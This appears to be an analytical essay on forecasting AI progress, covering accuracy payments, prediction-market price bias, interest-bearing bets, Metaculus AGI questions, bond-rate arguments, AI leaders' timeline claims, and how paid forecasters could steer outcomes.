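This ranking is weak evidence against paying forecasters for accuracy, since it rests on two tests and the groups differed in much more than their rewards. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH. The tournament had asked about 2024 instead of 2023, so Steinhardt had to judge its participants partly by Metaculus's newer forecasts for 2024, a method that favours Metaculus. He also thought AI specialists had done better than in the casual conversations he remembered from the year before, partly because they were now making formal forecasts with a small reward for accuracy.

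Paying forecasters for accuracy also can't elicit information they have promised to keep secret. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and the tournament wrote that he had known GPT-4's MMLU score for months before the public did, and so had declined to answer the MMLU question.

The contest's longest-range forecast was also too low. In 2021 its entrants expected a MATH score of 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. By then the best models were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem subset of the test. Metaculus also had a question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which was due to resolve in August 2025. Although its answer was a number, the question was still unresolved in October, and forecasters were still waiting for their scores.

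Forecasters can overestimate AI progress as well as underestimate it. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* compared survey forecasts of the best benchmark scores in 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

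Metaculus's record on AI is also mixed. Its tournament *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) offered $50,000 in prizes and ended in 2023. A review published by Open Philanthropy (2023) describes two earlier analyses of the site's AI forecasts. One found weak and inconclusive evidence that the forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred, and the other found that their Brier scores were worse than those of the site's forecasts in general.

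### Selling a forecast before the event

Prediction markets pay for accuracy in a different way, because traders can profit before the outcome is known. They buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a trader buys a contract on an AI milestone in 2036 for 40 cents. If new evidence next year persuades other people that the milestone is likely, and the price rises to 60 cents, she can sell and make 20 cents. Like the self-resolving markets described earlier, this rewards her for predicting what later forecasters will believe.

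Resale doesn't remove the effect of the wait, because the buyer must either wait for the final payment or find another buyer. At 5% interest, $1 in ten years is worth about 61 cents today (1 ÷ 1.05¹⁰). If a contract pays $1 in ten years should an event happen, a trader who is 90% sure of the event and intends to hold the contract should therefore pay no more than about 55 cents. Anyone who reads that price as a probability would think the trader was only 55% sure.

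Traders also struggle to find someone to take the other side. A second trader can bet against the event by buying a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen. Together the two must put up the full dollar that the winner will receive. If both think the event is 90% likely, one will pay up to 55 cents and the other up to 6 cents, which leaves them 39 cents short. A trade makes sense to both only if their probabilities differ by at least 63 percentage points, for example 90% and 27%. Anyone with an estimate between those two does better to keep the money in the bank, unless they expect to resell at a profit.

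#### Why prices drift towards 50%

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, showed that the wait for a payout should push prices towards 50 cents. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 80 cents, and traders need a 10% return to justify the wait. They will buy only if they think the event is more than 88% likely (0.80 × 1.1). Betting against it costs 20 cents, so they will do that only if they think the event is less than 78% likely (1 − 0.20 × 1.1). The wait therefore excludes buyers whose estimates are up to 8 points above the price, but sellers only up to 2 points below it. If traders' estimates cluster around a single value, more buyers than sellers drop out and the price falls. For unlikely events, the same process raises the price.

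They tested this on more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a betting site whose markets covered sport, politics and other events.

| Price | How often the event happened, all markets | How often it happened, political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained. A trader could have made an average of 9.55% by buying every contract above 50 cents and selling every one below it, but the profit disappears for someone who discounts the future at 25% a year. The Intrade markets lasted less than two years, so we can't tell from them how large the bias would be over ten years.

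At 5% interest, a contract that pays $1 in a year is worth at most about 95 cents today, even to someone certain it will pay out, but some traders paid more. Page and Clemen suggest that these traders may have enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price that others would see. A contract on a distant AI milestone could attract the same kinds of trader, since few others have a reason to hold it.

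A biased price can still be more useful than the alternatives. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared a small election market in Iowa with 964 polls over five American presidential elections. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time. But polls measure how people would vote today, so they aren't really forecasts, and an election has a fixed date only months away.

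#### Paying interest on bets

Paying traders interest while they wait is the obvious remedy, but Intrade did this for balances above $20,000 and its prices were still biased. Page and Clemen thought its best traders might have been able to earn more by using the same money for many short-term bets.

Two large prediction markets have begun paying interest on open positions, Kalshi in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. By early 2026 they were paying 3.25% and 4% respectively, according to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026). No market lasting much more than a year had opened and resolved under these policies, so Maresca simulated one with language models as the traders.

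Each simulated market had ten traders, all run by GPT-5.2, who received partial information about an event with a true probability of either 5% or 95%. The event was either four days or two years away, and the traders could put their money into a safe investment or a risky one instead. Maresca ran 100 markets of each type.

| Wait | Interest on bets | Average error in the final price | Share of wealth in the market |
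|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | no | 2.0 points | 75% |
| 2 years | no | 2.8 points | 17% |
| 2 years | yes | 2.1 points | 62% |

Interest removed about 83% of the extra error that the longer wait caused. Without interest, that extra error was only 0.72 points, compared with about 6 points in the theory Maresca was testing. One possible reason for the gap is that his traders had equally good information at both horizons, whereas people usually know less about distant events. Language models may also trade differently from people. The change in participation is more interesting, because a market with little money in it is easier to manipulate.

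Interest would help less with a ten-year AI contract if traders could earn more elsewhere. If the price stays steady and the market pays 4% a year, two traders who could earn 5% elsewhere must still disagree by about 15 percentage points for both to expect to gain from trading, down from 63 without interest. If they could expect 10% a year from shares, even complete disagreement wouldn't be enough. The platforms also pay interest on a contract's current value, so a trader whose contract falls from 50 cents to 25 earns half as much interest, even if she is eventually proved right.

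### Metaculus and the date of general AI

Metaculus avoids these problems because forecasters stake nothing. They enter a probability or a range of dates, and the site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. When a question resolves, forecasters receive a score that becomes part of their public record. The site offers cash prizes only in tournaments.

A forecaster who is 90% sure can therefore say 90%, however far away the event is. But she risks no money by leaving an old forecast in place or entering a careless one. She also has to wait as long for her score on a question about the 2030s as she would for a deferred payment.

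Metaculus's two best-known AI questions ask when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will be publicly announced. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weakly general system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the general one, from about 1,900.

The second date has become later. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, reported in 2025 that the median had been 2031 in December 2024. Forecasters didn't necessarily become more sceptical. Someone who always gives the event a 10% chance of happening in the next year, if it hasn't happened yet, will always have a median about six and a half years away, so her date moves one year later each year. Metaculus's median was roughly six or seven years away in December 2024 and a little over six in July 2026. Forecasters seem to have left the expected wait almost unchanged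 over 19 months of rapid progress.

#### What the questions actually ask

Both questions define general AI by a list of tests that a single system must pass.

| "Weakly general" AI must | "General" AI must |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test like that of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges trying to expose it |
| Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Score 90% on average on MMLU, and at least 75% in every subject |
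| Match a good student on SAT mathematics, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot body |

Some of these conditions have little to do with how capable AI is. Developers train their models on huge amounts of internet text, which probably includes more than ten SAT papers, so a model that answers every question correctly might still not qualify. The Loebner Prize no longer takes place, so someone would have to organise an equivalent test. A forecaster who thinks AI already has all the abilities on the first list could therefore still answer 2028.

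Progress on the second list has been very uneven. GPT-4 came within four points of the required MMLU average in 2023, but assembling the model car depends on robotics. Requiring a system to pass every test also delays the date. With an 80% chance of passing each of the four tests by 2032, the chance of passing all four is 41% if the results are independent, although it could be as high as 80% if the same advance decides them all.

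These definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement with LEAP, whose experts gave a central date of 2050. LEAP's definition doesn't require a robot body, but it sets a much higher standard for professional work. The 18-year gap is therefore very weak evidence of whether points or prizes produce better forecasts.

### What interest rates might reveal about AI timelines

In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using a much larger market, the bond market, to forecast advanced AI. They argued that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high. Bond investors have a great deal of money at stake, and someone who bets against bonds can profit well before advanced AI arrives. If other investors come to expect advanced AI and the real rate on a 30-year bond that pays everything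 at the end rises from 2% to 5%, the bond loses 58% of its value.

The argument starts from a standard formula in economics,

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%, because few would save for a future in which they expected to be rich anyway.

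Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that expecting a catastrophe would also raise real interest rates, because people save less if they don't expect to live to spend the money. The argument therefore works whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. They supported it with data from many countries, in which higher expected growth went with higher real rates. Because long-term real rates were low at the time, at about 1.5% for 30-year US government bonds, they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

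But interest rates are a poor guide to smaller probabilities. Suppose a dollar in 30 years will be worth almost nothing to investors if AI has made everyone very rich or killed them, and that nothing else changes. A 10% chance that one of these happens would lower the price of a 30-year bond by about 10%, but raise its yearly interest rate by only about a third of a percentage point.

| Chance of either outcome within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
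|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 5.4 points |

Low rates are therefore hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that AI will probably transform the world within 30 years, but they are compatible with a belief that the chance is 10%. Rates also depend on government borrowing, central banks and ageing populations, any of which could offset or cause a change of this size. By 2025 the real rate on 30-year US bonds had risen to about 2.5%. In this simple model, a 25% chance of transformative AI could explain the whole rise, but so could larger government deficits.

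A second objection is that growth may not benefit everyone. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which would lower interest rates. Investors might also be wrong, or might not have thought about the question. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish replied that anyone who believes this can make money by betting against bonds. But the bet pays off early only if other investors change their minds, and it can lose money for years before they do. The inflation-swap traders described earlier also had large sums at stake, and all of their ten-year rates were too high.

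In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the market's reaction more directly by looking at US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after the releases and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases made investors expect transformative AI sooner. In the standard model, the fall means that investors either lowered their expectations of growth or saw extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. The number of releases was limited, so unrelated economic news could have affected the average. The fall might also reflect workers' fears for their jobs. In that case, investors could be taking AI more seriously even though interest rates moved in the opposite direction from the one Chow, Halperin and Mazlish predicted.

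## Developers' own forecasts beside those of outside experts

Leaders of AI companies know more about what their companies will build next than bond traders and contest entrants, who can only guess. In 2025 and 2026, several of these leaders named dates. Some of their statements are plans and some depend on a trend continuing, though they look alike in headlines. Few are precise enough to score.

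### A target, an extrapolation and a probability

In October 2025 OpenAI set deadlines of September 2026 for a system that could do the work of a research intern and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which it says would work under human supervision. OpenAI calls both dates goals, but The Information described them as a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A goal can differ from a prediction, because a company that privately expects to finish in 2029 might still set a 2028 deadline to motivate its staff.

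As far as anyone has reported, nobody at OpenAI earns more or less depending on whether the dates prove accurate. The company also judges its own success. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built the research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also published a figure of 3.1 workdays for the work its AI agents were doing. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Gear Live (2026) advises readers to treat the announcement as they would any company's assessment of its own work.

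Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of task AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Anthropic's own models went from four-minute software tasks in March 2024 to 12-hour tasks two years later. If the trend holds, the paper says, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

That conclusion doesn't depend much on the faster rate. A two-week task takes a person about 80 hours. Starting from 12 hours in March 2026, models would reach 80 hours in about 11 months if task length doubles every four months, and in about 19 months if it doubles every seven. Both dates fall in 2027.

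The 12-hour starting point, METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 at a 50% success rate, is less certain. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, going from the low end of that range to the high end would take almost 15 months. METR's tests included only 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

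Anthropic's extrapolation also seems to carry no reward or penalty for accuracy. Anthropic said only what would follow if the trend continued, so it will not have been wrong if the trend breaks.

The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw about a 30% chance that an AI would build its successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028. In principle, the 60% forecast can be scored, and will get a Brier score of 0.16 if the event happens in time and 0.36 if it doesn't. But one result would be weak evidence of his skill, since events with a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten. There is no known prize or bet on the answer, and no agreed judge of what counts as "no human involvement".

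Other leaders have made broader claims, which Murphy and colleagues collected to compare with the forecasts of LEAP's experts.

| Speaker | When | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI will almost certainly exceed all humans combined by 2030 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI will probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
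| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Something like AGI may arrive in 5 to 10 years, possibly nearer 5 |

### Company leaders and company staff

LEAP's experts expected much slower change than some AI leaders described. Their median forecast was that the number of white-collar jobs in the United States would grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, below the 6.8% implied by the recent trend. Amodei had said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and Musk had endorsed a post predicting that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030.

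Murphy and colleagues found no pattern of faster forecasts from the panel's industry members than from its economists. Such a pattern would be expected if working in the AI industry were enough to make people expect rapid progress. The researchers compared each pair of the panel's four professions on 68 forecasts, for a total of 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Many of the 68 forecasts came from different parts of the same question, so the excess of 12 is weak evidence that the professions differ.

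The comparison is weaker evidence about the companies in the table, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if all 20 expected faster progress than every one of the other 56, the industry median would only move from the middle of those 56 forecasts to about a third of the way from the fastest to the slowest.

Comparing the 20 employees directly with the panel's 68 economists would not settle the matter either, because samples that small could easily miss a moderate difference. A difference would usually be statistically significant only if a randomly chosen employee gave a faster forecast than a randomly chosen economist about 65% of the time or more. In the interviews with 25 researchers mentioned earlier, however, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier laboratories.

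### Paying experts by the hour

A larger questionnaire, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, allows a second comparison. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

Experts earned $100 an hour for between five and ten hours, and superforecasters earned $60 an hour. Members of the public received a flat $30 or $40. The most insightful written explanations also won prizes, including ten of $500 for the experts. The researchers describe no payment for accuracy. The survey still took an average of eight hours, so a generous fee can buy a lot of an expert's time without rewarding accuracy.

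Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios like LEAP's. They then forecast the American economy both overall and under each scenario. The table shows average probabilities and median growth forecasts.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Annual growth in the late 2040s | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
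| AI industry and policy staff | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists and the AI specialists largely agreed about the pace of AI but differed more about how very capable AI would affect growth. Members of each group disagreed with one another even more than the two groups did, and Karger and colleagues attributed most of this disagreement, too, to views about AI's economic effects rather than its pace.

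Even when told to assume rapid progress, the industry and policy staff expected 60% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2030, compared with 62.6% in 2025. This forecast doesn't directly contradict Amodei's warning, because the measure includes unemployed people looking for jobs. But it is hard to reconcile with Musk's prediction, since few people would keep looking if no jobs were left.

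The study can't show what industry staff think on their own, because the main results combine their answers with those of policy specialists. The researchers also invited roughly 2,200 people in the industry, and 30 finished the survey. Before giving their probabilities, respondents read that LEAP's experts had expected 22.3% of their panel to choose the rapid scenario. Seeing the same number may have made the groups' answers more similar.

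Karger and colleagues, who paid forecasters by the hour, also compared their results with those of a February 2026 LEAP survey, which paid for accuracy. This is one of the closest available comparisons of the two payment methods for AI forecasts. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance in LEAP and a 10% chance in the hourly-paid study, but economists' median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.5% in both.

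Pay is only one possible reason for the gap in the first figure. The two surveys recruited different economists and ran at somewhat different times. The wording may also matter, since respondents in the hourly-paid study estimated the chance that "rapid" would be a future panel's most common choice, while those in LEAP's first survey estimated its share of the votes.

The researchers checked each person's answers for contradictions and invited people to correct them, which could improve forecasts without paying respondents for accuracy. The corrections changed the group results only slightly, but they let a reader compare a respondent's overall forecast with her forecasts for each scenario.

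### Why the leaders' dates are earlier

Differing definitions explain some of the gap between leaders and experts. Altman and Hassabis spoke of AGI without setting a test for it, and nobody has asked them LEAP's exact questions. LEAP's 2050 date for AGI also allows for the time panellists will take to agree that it exists.

But for Anthropic, the definitions make the gap harder to explain. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science office that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, this AI would have to surpass the most capable humans at tasks such as directing experiments and making videos, work alone for weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. LEAP's AGI has to outperform only a 90th-percentile professional, yet Anthropic's forecast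 for its harder milestone was more than 20 years earlier than LEAP's forecast for AGI.

Selection is a more promising explanation. People who expect advanced AI soon are more likely to found a company to build it, and journalists are more likely to quote the boldest of them. Selection may have had the opposite effect on the laboratory staff in LEAP's sample. Employees of leading laboratories were less likely than other experts to accept LEAP's invitation, and those who believed they were two years from AGI may have been too busy to fill in a monthly survey.

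Seniority could affect forecasts for two reasons. A chief executive sees the whole company's research results, budget and plans for new data centres, while an engineer may know only one project well. A chief executive also speaks for the company in public, whereas LEAP publishes its members' forecasts as group totals. A private survey that put the same questions to leaders and staff could help separate these explanations. If leaders gave later dates in private than in public, publicity would be the likely reason. If not, they might know more or be more optimistic.

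### What developers know and what they stand to gain

The best argument for listening to developers is that they test models long before anyone else can. One forecaster in the contests described earlier knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before it became public. Developers also know which training methods have recently failed, which outsiders may never learn. This knowledge should help most with forecasts for the next year or two. A six-month head start helps little with forecasts for 2050, because the outcome depends on research nobody has done yet.

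Developers also have reasons to give early dates. Investors will pay more for a company that seems close to automating much of the economy, and ambitious researchers want to work where the breakthrough will happen. The effect on regulation is harder to predict, because an early date may lead a government to support domestic companies or to restrict them. The economists who had most to gain from publicity made the boldest growth forecasts, and company leaders have far more to gain than those economists did.

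The developers' records matter too, because having an interest in a forecast doesn't make it wrong. Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. Judging by LEAP's later date for AGI, few experts would say that it had. One LEAP panellist called Amodei's prediction that AI would do 90% of coding within six months "a fantastic dud". But AI was writing over 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, so the prediction looks less wrong for his own company than for the whole country.

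Outside experts have mostly predicted gains in AI test scores too late, both in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and on LEAP's programming question. Developers' leaders, by contrast, have tended to predict sweeping changes too early. Because these are different kinds of question, neither record shows whose date for AGI will be closer.

### When forecasters can change the outcome

In the learning-to-forecast experiments, participants' forecasts moved the price they were predicting. Developers influence outcomes more directly, because they decide how quickly to train a model and whether to release it. Gear Live reports that after security incidents in July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for models it planned to release. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that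 OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests.

Nothing suggests that anyone's forecast influenced these decisions. But they show that a developer's own choices can make a forecast right or wrong, and paying its managers for accurate forecasts would give them a financial interest in those choices.

Suppose a manager believes her company has a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by the deadline, and an organiser pays her $100 × (1 − Brier score). If she reports 60%, she expects to earn $76. If she quietly moves staff to another project, so that the chance falls to 10%, and then reports 10%, she expects to earn $91. Raising the chance to 90% and reporting that would also earn her an expected $91, but delaying a project is usually easier than speeding one up.

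The problem goes beyond the Brier score. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability *p* expects to earn

$100 × (1 − *p* + *p*²),

which is lowest at 50% and rises towards both ends. Under every strictly proper scoring rule, expected pay for honest reports forms a curve that bends upwards in this way, so the highest pay always comes from certainty. The feature that rewards a forecaster for learning more about the outcome also rewards her for fixing it.

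In 2009, Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo analysed how rewarding forecasts can give forecasters a reason to influence the outcome. In one of their examples, a company's internal market on whether a product will be released could tempt employees to sabotage the release. The researchers identified the proper scoring rules that never reward an action the organiser would regret. One simple method is to add a fixed bonus to the score if the organiser's preferred outcome happens. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so forecasters still do best by reporting honestly.

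| What the manager does | Chance of the milestone | Expected pay | Expected pay with a $100 bonus if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays the project | 10% | $91 | $101 |
| Nothing | 60% | $76 | $136 |
| Speeds it up | 90% | $91 | $181 |

With the bonus, delay costs her $35 instead of earning her $15. But the organiser may have to pay twice as much, and Shi and colleagues proved that the extra cost can grow in proportion to the number of forecasters. The bonus also triples her reward for hurrying, from $15 to $45. An organiser who wants a company's new product to ship on time would welcome this, but an organiser of AI forecasts would have to decide whether it wanted the milestone to come sooner, and might end up paying a developer for skipping safety tests.

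### Ways to limit steering

The simplest protection is to keep the stakes small. An engineer who can raise the chance of the milestone only from 60% to 61% gains 21 cents under the original formula. Chief executives have more influence, but a $100 prize would hardly matter to them compared with the value of their shares. The risk is greater in a prediction market, where someone could bet thousands of dollars on a delay they already know about, or bet on a delay and then cause it. But small stakes also give forecasters little reason to do careful research.

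Anonymity could help an employee who expects AGI in 2045 but does not want to contradict a chief executive who has told investors 2028. The organiser could use confidential ID numbers, as the Philadelphia Fed does, to score and pay her without publishing her name. In a group as small as 27, colleagues might still guess who she is. Anonymity also would not prevent steering, because she could still delay a project and be paid for her forecast, and outsiders would find it harder to notice that she had profited.

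Questions that assume a given pace of progress can reduce a developer's influence on the answer. Economists in the hourly-paid study forecast growth assuming rapid AI progress, so their answers didn't depend on whether developers paused. But the organiser can score such a forecast only if the assumption comes true, and the economists gave rapid progress only a 14% chance. Karger and colleagues also caution that a world with rapid progress would probably differ from one with slower progress in ways unrelated to AI.

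A similar question about a milestone might assume that no leading developer pauses training for more than a month, and be cancelled if one does. This would protect outside forecasters from losing money because of a pause they could not foresee, but it could also give a developer a reason to pause. Suppose everyone receives $50 if the question is cancelled. A manager who forecast 90% and now expects her company to miss the deadline would earn only $19 if the question resolved as no, so a pause would earn her $31 more.

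Outside judges can stop a developer from simply declaring success, which would be easier for it than changing the pace of research. They would have been useful for OpenAI's research intern target, and OpenAI could still appoint some for its 2028 target. The judges would need a written test and access to unreleased models. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system to be commercially available, so a developer could delay that milestone by withholding a finished model. The test would also have to be hard enough, and METR is already running short of tasks that can measure the best models.

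An organiser can avoid most of these problems by choosing questions to suit the forecaster. For example, the organiser could pay Anthropic's staff for accuracy when they predict Google DeepMind's next test scores, or how many American companies will be using AI in two years. They know far more about these subjects than most people and have little control over the results. The organiser could pay them a flat fee for answering questions about their own company's milestones.
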